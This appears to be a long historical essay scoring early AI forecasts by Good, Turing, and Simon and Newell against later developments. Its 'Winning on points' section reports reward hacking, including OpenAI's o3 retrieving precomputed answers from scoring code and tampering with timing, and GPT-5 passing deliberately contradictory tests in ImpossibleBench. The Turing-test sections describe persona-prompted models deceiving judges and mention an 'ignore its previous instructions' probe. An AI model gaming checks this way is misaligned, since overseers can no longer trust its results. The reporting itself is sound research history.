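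The advice taker would have been less literal than an ordinary program because users could leave out the steps. But somebody would still have had to tell it the facts, including many that people never think to say, such as that they would not trade a son's life for £200.

### Good's translation condition

In a 1962 essay, Good noted that programmers were combining elementary instructions into larger units that made more sense to people, so that they could change a program in minutes instead of weeks. He expected this work to grow exponentially for about eight years and wondered where it would level off. He thought an important question was whether people could effectively program a computer in ordinary typed language, and he believed this would become possible "if and only if nearly perfect mechanical translation becomes possible".

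The "only if" part means that effective programming in ordinary language requires nearly perfect translation, and the "if" part means that programming in ordinary language will be possible once such translation is.

Good reasoned that both tasks depend on meaning. He agreed with Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, that nearly perfect translation would need a deep analysis of semantic problems. These problems involved the logic of analogy, which the programming languages of the day hardly dealt with.

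Bar-Hillel had published a famous example of the difficulty in 1960. In it, a child looking for his toy box finds that "the box was in the pen". To translate the sentence into a language with different words for a writing pen and a playpen, a machine has to know how large toy boxes and both kinds of pen usually are. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving a machine all such knowledge "utterly chimerical". He and Good agreed that translation required an understanding of the subject, but Good was much more hopeful that machines would acquire it.

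Good thought that computers would be able to produce rougher translations even if machine intelligence turned out to have a low ceiling. They would use a little intelligence and an immense memory, though the results would seem uninspired. *Computers*, a popular book from the same period, said that people were already working on a telephone that would turn spoken English into French. Good's condition therefore depends heavily on the words "nearly perfect", which he did not define.

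### From compilers to instruction-tuned models

A compiler translates a program from a notation that suits people into instructions for the machine. In 1957 John Backus and his colleagues at IBM described FORTRAN, a language that looks something like algebra. In one of their examples, a programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions, perhaps saving him days of work. The first results were wrong because he had made a mistake in one of his statements, and the compiler had translated it exactly as written.

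Programs that accepted restricted English came next. BASEBALL, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, answered questions about American League games. When asked where the Red Sox played on July 7, it filled in a form with the team, month and day, marked the place as unknown, and searched its records for a match. Robert Lindsay's SAD SAM built a model of a family from English sentences and used it to work out how two people were related. Both programs handled freely worded questions, but only within a very narrow subject.

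About 1970 Terry Winograd, at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks around a table. When a user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box", SHRDLU replied that it took "it" to mean the taller block. This required interpretation, since either block could have been "it". But Winograd had supplied the knowledge of blocks by hand, and nobody found a practical way to do the same for everything else people talk about.

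Language models acquired much of that knowledge from text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned only to predict text, not to follow instructions. When a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it could produce a list of similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old, instead of an explanation, because the list was a plausible continuation of the text.

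In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they changed this. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers.

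If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. In the last stage, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. They subtracted a penalty when its answers drifted too far from those it would have given before this stage, because a model can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

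The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were much better at doing what people asked. Contractors preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as offering reasons when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

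Good anticipated something like this training in a 1962 essay. He suggested that programming techniques alone might not be enough, and that a machine with brain-like networks might have to learn as a baby does, first from demonstrations with positive and negative reinforcement and then from conversation with reinforcement. OpenAI's procedure closely resembles this, but InstructGPT began with a model that had already learned from far more text than any baby hears, and 40 contractors could not have taught it much without that text.

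### How the condition fared

Machine translation improved much more slowly than its early supporters had hoped. In 1966 an American government committee found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding fell sharply. In 2018 a team at Microsoft claimed to have matched human quality in translating Chinese news into English. Samuel Läubli and colleagues soon showed that judges still preferred human translations when they read whole documents instead of separate sentences.

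A limited form of programming in English had appeared by 2021. OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on computer code, solved 28.8 per cent of 164 short programming problems described in English at the first attempt. If this counts as effective programming, it arrived before translation was nearly perfect, and the "only if" half of Good's prediction is wrong. Good could reply that a system that fails seven times in ten is not effective. By February 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the name "vibe coding", people were describing the software they wanted and accepting code they had barely read. The 2025 report of the main annual translation competition was subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Judged by these later developments, the two abilities arrived at nearly the same time, much as Good expected.

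The "if" half looks weaker, because a translator can often pass an ambiguity on to the reader. "Send a reminder to everyone who hasn't paid" can be translated into French without deciding what to do about Mr Brown, but a machine that has to send the letters must decide. The best translation programs of the late 2010s were excellent at translation but could not carry out instructions, because nobody had built them to.

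Good's reason for linking the two tasks held up better. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and tested it mainly on translation. Networks of the same design later learned to write programs from descriptions in English. Good did not foresee that networks could learn both tasks from examples, without anyone first working out the deep semantic analysis that he and Masterman thought necessary.

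### Following instructions in 2025

Recent tests measure two different skills, and models do not always have both. One is following many instructions exactly at the same time. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68 per cent of the words when given all 500. A literal machine of 1950 with enough memory would have included every word, though it could not have written the report.

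The other skill is supplying what an instruction leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) removed requirements from instructions and checked whether models met them anyway. The models did so 41.1 per cent of the time, but a new version of the model or a small change of wording could make them fail. So a firm's program might treat Brown sensibly for months and then begin sending him reminders.

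People often reveal what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models over several messages. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models tended to guess the missing details early, attempt a full answer and then stick too closely to it. Conant's computer would have asked for the missing information. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested, so the figure describes performance in 2025 rather than a fixed limit.

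### Winning on points

The kind of nominal victory Wiener described is now a routine problem in training. In 2016 OpenAI researchers reported on a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

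That program had no information about the purpose of a race. Current language models can usually describe a task's purpose, so a similar failure means something different in them. In June 2025 the research organisation METR reported on software-writing tests of OpenAI's o3 model. In one test, which asked for a calculation to run faster, o3 wrote code that found the answer already computed by the scoring software, returned it and interfered with the timing. METR found similar behaviour in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of AI research tasks, where the scoring method was often visible to the model, but in under 1 per cent of runs on a larger set of other tasks.

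METR then asked o3 whether a solution like this fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. An interpreting machine has to work out what an instruction was meant to achieve and also act on it, and o3 did only the first. This complicates the hope that a machine with enough common sense would avoid the problem Wiener warned about. Training rewards high scores, and a model may learn to pursue them even when it can tell that doing so doesn't serve the intended purpose.

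*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures this more directly. They altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description. A model that follows the description must fail, so every pass shows that the model put its score ahead of the description. On one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time. Telling models to stop and report a faulty test reduced the passes, but less on these larger tasks than on short exercises.

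## Alan Turing's fifty-year prediction

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he predicted roughly when one would succeed. His forecast is easier to score than most early ones because he gave a date, a time limit, a percentage and a memory size.

### The imitation game

Turing started from a party game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator sends them typed questions and has to say which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and most people since have taken the interrogator's job to be telling the machine from the human.

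The interrogator can ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves an easy chess problem and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764. The answer given, 105621, is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later says that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

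Turing accepted that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might lose because it thinks in a way quite unlike a person. Turing considered this a very strong objection, but one that would not matter if a machine won anyway.

### What he predicted, and when

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, or 125 megabytes, to play the imitation game well. By "well" he meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

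Turing's forecast requires the machine to win only three games in ten, so interrogators could still identify it more often than not. Random guessing would be right half the time. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, points out that the five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of the prediction, not the test. To pass the test, the machine must make the interrogator go wrong as often as when the players are a man and a woman. Many writers treat the prediction and the test as the same thing. *Understanding Is a Process*, for instance, says Turing expected a machine to pass his test by 2000.

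Turing's other forecast of 1950 was about language. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, but he expected usage and educated opinion to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Two years later, Turing gave a much longer estimate in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. When Newman raised the case of a machine that had to face the game with "no questions barred", Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before one stood any chance. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites this exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* to reject the idea that he expected a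 machine to pass around 2000.

The two estimates don't conflict, because they concern different tests, and a machine may pass the easier one decades before the harder one. In the 1950 test, the machine had to fool an average person three times in ten after five minutes of questioning. On the radio, Turing described a jury that would judge many times, sometimes with a real man answering, and Newman's question allowed the jury to ask anything.

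### Where the billion digits came from

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity in 1950 ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. Turing favoured the low end. He also thought that people use only a very small fraction of that capacity for the higher kinds of thinking and most of it for keeping visual impressions, which a machine answering typed questions could largely do without. He wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that.

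Turing based his storage figure on a disputed estimate of the brain's capacity and a guess about how much of that capacity thinking requires. The figure was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer, though he thought engineers could already build a store of 10<sup>7</sup> bits. He saw no need for faster machines, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

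The program was the difficulty. Turing reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits,

which is enough to fill the store, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

In this calculation, Turing assumed the fifty years rather than deriving them, and worked out how many programmers the job would require. With six hundred programmers, the same calculation gives five years. He offered no other calculation for the date, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would be to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment.

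### Educating a child machine

After this calculation, Turing remarked that a quicker method seemed desirable. He suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. If so, the programming would be fairly easy, and the teaching might take about as much work as educating a human child.

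Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment taking the place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it, and doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation.

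Turing had taught a small machine of this kind by reward and punishment, and he saw that a pupil taught only this way cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. At one signal a second, day and night, a teacher would need almost 32 years to convey 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits.

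Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for facts and orders. One of his child machines might start with a complete system of logic. If its established facts included the rule that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher told it to do its homework, it would derive the order and begin.

Language models such as InstructGPT also got most of their information from text and only a little from rewards. However, they needed so much text that Turing's estimate of the education required was far too low for machines of this type.

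### The contests of 2000 and 2014

An ordinary new desktop computer in 2000 might have 128 megabytes of memory, almost exactly the 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits Turing had predicted. But his forecast about the game was wrong at its date because the programming, which he had called the main problem, was not ready. The American businessman Hugh Loebner had funded a yearly contest based on the game since 1991, and the programs entered in 2000 came nowhere near the success rate Turing had predicted.

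In June 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a program had passed the Turing test. Ten of the thirty judges took it for a human after five minutes. The program posed as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and ignorance. Turing would have allowed this, since he said on the radio that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks". But the organisers treated the 30 per cent in his forecast as a pass mark, and ten out of thirty is too few to show that the true rate was even that high. IEEE Spectrum rejects the claim that Goostman passed.

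### The San Diego experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a much more careful version and released the results in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal article, describes two experiments of the same design, one with 126 psychology students and the other with 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific.

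Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages on a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and then said which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

The machines were three language models and a version of ELIZA, the chatbot from the 1960s. Some models received only the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game and recent news. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

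| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. A careless experiment could also produce that result, so they included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators easily identified ELIZA as a machine, which shows they were trying to tell the humans from the machines.

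Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of its games. A machine that talked exactly like a person would be chosen only half the time, so the interrogators must have noticed real differences between the two witnesses and mistaken them for signs that the machine was the human.

Turing's own threshold was lower, at 30 per cent. With a persona, both models easily exceeded it in both groups. Without one, they exceeded it among the Prolific participants but fell just short among the students. ELIZA came within three points of it on Prolific, which suggests the 1950 threshold was not very demanding.

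An easier version of the game had already produced results near Turing's figure in 2023. *Who are you?* reports that in an online game of two-minute chats with a single unseen partner, 1.5 million players identified the partner correctly 68 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent when it was a program. But Jones and Bergen note that in earlier experiments with two witnesses side by side, as Turing specified, participants identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. On the strict reading, his forecast came true in about 75 years instead of 50.

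### Longer games and other judges

Five minutes is short, and the games in San Diego were in English with American participants. Jones and Bergen later tested longer games, with 205 new participants from Prolific and a compulsory fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. In the five-minute games on Prolific, Llama had won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent, so the extra time may have helped people a little against both. Participants still picked each language model as the human more often than they picked the real person.

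People wrote the persona prompt, so some of the credit for the deception may belong to them. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) instead had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for a test in Finnish, and in May 2026 they set it against 36 volunteers. Before the test, they predicted that the judges would beat chance, because Finnish is much scarcer than English in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language.

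The judges could ask whatever they liked for as long as they liked, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. With so few games, judges who can pick out the human about two times in three could have produced this result. The software also helped the model by telling it how long the human's answer was, so that it could match the length.

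Sixteen of the judges gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for thinking a writer was human, in 23 judgments. They were right in two of these, wrong in fifteen and undecided in six. They expected a machine to write stiffly, so they mistook a machine that wrote colloquially for a human.

In another variant, *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real group discussions with ones that a model had written in full and picked the real one 61 per cent of the time.

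Turing estimated on the radio that it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine "stands a chance". If that means a test in which ordinary people can ask it anything for an hour, the Finnish result suggests that he was too cautious and that it took about 74 years. Expert interrogators might do better. In San Diego, the most accurate interrogators were the few who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, and nobody in these experiments trained the judges to do that.

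### How much storage it took

Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can work out its size. It has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, that comes to

405 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> binary digits,

or 810 gigabytes. This is about 6,500 times what Turing allowed. Rounding each weight to four bits, which usually costs a model some accuracy, would still leave about 1,600 times his figure.

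The result falls inside the range Turing quoted for a whole brain. He may have been wrong to think that conversation needs only a small fraction of the brain's capacity, but one large model isn't enough to prove it. Meta built Llama to write programs, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, and a program that only had to chat like a student for five minutes could presumably be smaller. Jones and Bergen did not test a model of the size Turing predicted, so this part of the forecast remains unproven.

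Turing was clearly wrong about speed, at least for machines of this kind. Llama does at least one multiplication per weight for each word or piece of a word it produces. EDSAC, at 650 instructions a second, would have needed about twenty years to produce each one.

### Whether people speak of machines thinking

Turing's forecast about language had also not come true by its target date. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, a New Atlantis essay that predates language models, argued that usage had, if anything, moved in the opposite direction, because people who said a computer was "trying" or "wanting" to do something increasingly knew that this was a figure of speech.

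The same essay accuses Turing of contradicting himself, because he starts his paper by calling it absurd to settle whether machines think by a Gallup poll but later appeals to what the public will say. The accusation is unfair. Turing predicted only that people would come to speak of machines as thinking, and a poll is a good way to test that prediction. He never claimed that this change in usage would show that machines think.

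Few polls are suitable, however, because pollsters usually ask about something else. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and a colleague asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT. Two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it, according to TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'*. "Some degree" could mean very little, though consciousness is a bigger claim than thinking. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to create original ideas. Thirty-eight per cent said a great deal or a fair amount, and 52 per cent said not much or not at all.

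Ordinary usage has moved further than these answers suggest. Chatbots display the word "thinking" while the user waits, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a paper from Anthropic, uses "think" in its title without quotation marks.

But Turing specified *educated* opinion, and many educated people still dispute that machines think. In TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious*, Colombatto says that most experts reject the public's majority view that AI is conscious. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Ball reports that speakers at a 2025 Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper were fairly unanimous in calling the test meaningless. He also describes the people in Silicon Valley who say that language models think like humans as some of the most gullible anywhere.

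### Imitation and thought

Jefferson had made the main objection before Turing published. In a 1949 lecture, he said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. On this view, a machine that wins the game has only imitated a thinker.

Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard rules out other people as well. Nobody can feel another person's thoughts, so we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination on the sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could consistently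 answer like this.

The New Atlantis objects that we don't use people's answers to infer that they think. We assume on sight that any human being thinks, and if the answers are incoherent, we conclude that the person is drunk, stupid or ill. This seems right as a description of human psychology. But a rule that applies only to humans doesn't help us judge anything else, so someone who has to decide whether a machine thinks will need to look at what it does.

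A more damaging criticism is that people attribute minds to things too readily. Ball argues that Turing misjudged this tendency, and that some users took even ELIZA for a human. The San Diego results partly weaken this criticism. If the tendency were enough to win the game, ELIZA would have done about as well as the models with a persona, but it did far worse. But GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it is a much more capable program.

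That comparison suggests that these games did not measure what Turing had in mind. Turing's examiner pressed the witness on the meaning of a line of verse, but Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Several traits that made a witness seem human, such as making typing errors and not knowing things, have little to do with intelligence. Bergen told Dolan that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since everyone already knows that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

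Segersven and Henttonen think that dismissing a machine's conversation as mere mimicry underrates how much a speaker has to know to pass as a member of a community. They have some evidence from an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

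## Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957, in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon made four predictions and allowed ten years for them, where Turing had allowed fifty for his. Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and later won the Nobel prize in economics. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and they published it as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

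The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted all four predictions in order to attack them. Within ten years:

1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
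4. Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Simon also said that some machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this last forecast, so only the four narrower predictions can be scored.

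### The Logic Theorist

The main evidence behind the talk was the Logic Theorist, a program Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw, a RAND programmer. It first ran in 1956 and searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Finding a proof is harder than the routine work of checking one, because many steps are allowed at each point and most of them don't lead to the theorem.

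The program worked backwards from the theorem, searching for something already known that had a similar form. For example, the theorem "if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*" can be proved from the axiom "if *A* or *A*, then *A*". Replacing *A* with not-*p* gives "if not-*p* or not-*p*, then not-*p*". *Principia* defines "*p* implies *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", so "not-*p* or not-*p*" means "*p* implies not-*p*", which completes the proof.

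When no known result matched the theorem directly, the program looked for one that would prove the theorem if something else were proved first, then tried to prove that. *Allen Newell*, in *This Could Be Important*, counts this use of subgoals among the heuristics that the program's authors took from human problem solving. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often shortens a search but may miss the answer. The program proved 38 of the 52 theorems its authors gave it.

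Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the part of the talk in which Simon and Newell explained why this seemed so important. They said that computers had so far solved only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most of an executive's work doesn't fit that description. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody can say exactly what makes one draft better than another. The Logic Theorist had no efficient method for finding proofs either, but it had found them using heuristics. Simon and Newell concluded that computers could now begin on ill-structured problems as well.

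Simon and Newell admitted that successful examples were "still very few". Their other examples included a program that learned to tell the letters A and O apart, one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music.

But a proof in logic is about as well structured as a problem can be. The axioms, permitted steps and goal are all explicit, and the sick-leave policy has nothing like them. Even in logic, the heuristics were unnecessary. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that used a systematic method and, according to Dreyfus, proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. Newell and Simon could reply that they wanted to learn how people solve problems, which Wang's program was not designed to show. That is a fair defence of the Logic Theorist as psychology, but it does not support the prediction that a computer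 would be chess champion by 1967.

### How late each prediction came

The ten years ended on 14 November 1967. By then the best chess program, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, played about as well as modest club players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, about 29½ years after the deadline. diyhpl.us' *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* points out that the match was not for the world title. Kasparov kept his title, and IBM retired the machine without giving him a rematch. A stricter reading might put the delay at 39 years, counting to December 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik. The prediction's clause about the rules doesn't excuse the miss, because in 1967 no program was good enough for anyone to need to bar it.

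It is harder to say when the prediction about a theorem came true, because the program had to both discover and prove an important theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem was important, but the conjecture was more than a century old and Appel and Haken had planned the proof. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that Herbert Robbins had made in the 1930s and that good mathematicians had failed to settle. EQP found the whole proof, 29 years after the deadline, but Robbins had supplied the statement. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, treats this as a general difficulty with the prediction, since it depends on how far a program's output counts as a discovery.

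In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a result that fits the prediction's wording better, though it came 57½ years late. Its system AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and keeps the changes that score best on an automatic test. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 for 2 × 2 matrices, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found its method without being told that 48 was possible, and anyone can prove that the method works by multiplying out the formulas.

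The new matrix multiplication method improved on a figure that had stood for 56 years, but it makes little practical difference. For large *n* × *n* matrices, repeated use of Strassen's method takes a number of multiplications proportional to about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and the new method lowers the exponent only to about 2.79. Other known methods do much better in theory than either. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a proof for a question about factorials, one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The problem was minor, and people had chosen it. If none of these theorems is important enough to fulfill the prediction, it is at least 58 years late.

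Whether the music prediction came true is a matter of taste. Simon had heard from "a competent judge" that the Illinois computer's output was already interesting. The strongest early candidate for computer music of considerable value came from Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by the composer David Cope that recombined patterns from the works of dead composers. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces, one by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by a music theorist writing in Bach's style. Most of the listeners thought the program's piece was the real Bach and the theorist's was the computer's. This was 30 years after the deadline, and the listeners were not a panel of critics. Much of the credit also belongs to Bach, whose patterns the program reused, and Cope chose which of its pieces people heard.

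The prediction about psychology has not come true, because psychologists still state most of their theories in words or as statistical models. Newell and Simon did a great deal to make psychologists think of the mind as processing information, and some theories take the form of programs. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how Newell spent the rest of his career trying to overcome the inflexibility of the early programs and build a general theory of the mind, ending with a system called Soar. Conversable Economist omits the last six words of the prediction. Without them, any theory expressed in words would count, and the forecast would have been true the day Simon made it.

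| Prediction | First reasonable fulfilment | Delay after November 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | 29½ years |
| Important new theorem | EQP, October 1996, or AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 29 or 57½ years |
| Music of aesthetic value | Experiments in Musical Intelligence, 1997 | 30 years |
| Psychological theories as programs | None | Nearly 59 years so far |

### "Any work that a man can do"

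In 1960 Simon wrote an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He predicted that machines would "technologically" be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People now quote this sentence against him more often than any other.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like human-level machine intelligence, because Simon says in the next sentence that people will keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of job. Simon listed work that involves handling rough and irregular surroundings (such as operating earth-moving equipment), some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

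Comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade, does not require people to be better than machines at anything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or settle 4 complaints, while a clerk can process 5 invoices or settle 2 complaints. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes each of them to settle one complaint, the machine could process 25 invoices and the clerk only two and a half. The clerk therefore has a comparative advantage in complaints, and the firm gets more done if the clerk takes them.

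Simon's two sentences are therefore consistent even if he meant the first one literally. He marked the change of subject by beginning the first with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND paper, makes the same distinction. It argues that once people have solved the programming problems, the choice between a person and a computer will depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

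Muehlhauser is right that the sentence is misleading when quoted alone. Simon did not expect mass replacement of workers by 1980, and by "machines" he could have meant a different machine for each job rather than one general intelligence. But machines that could together do any human work would have to match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, which is human-level ability on most definitions. The sentence was plainly wrong as a forecast of what machines could do by 1980. Simon's economic forecast was much better. By 1985 firms had handed a lot of clerical calculation to computers, while people still drove excavators.

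### Chess and the core of thought

Like other early researchers, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that chess was the key to intelligence in general. Their reasoning was incomplete, because a machine might not need the judgment, planning and imagination that people need to play chess well.

The early chess programs were weak. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. The next year Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played two full-board games that its reviewers called passable. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their own program in 1958, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

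Outside opinion of the ten-year forecast varied. Dreyfus quotes a Soviet researcher who called it "conservative". The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes memories of Simon from a chess player who had read about the RAND program and laughed, as someone who "knew too much about chess".

The obvious difficulty was the size of the search. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, takes 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. At those averages, looking six half-moves ahead (three by each side) means considering 7<sup>6</sup>, or about 118,000, lines of play in checkers and 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, in chess. Bernstein's program considered only seven plausible moves in each position and looked four half-moves ahead. That left 7<sup>4</sup>, or 2,401, lines, which took the computer about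 eight minutes. The program could not find the best move if it was not among the seven.

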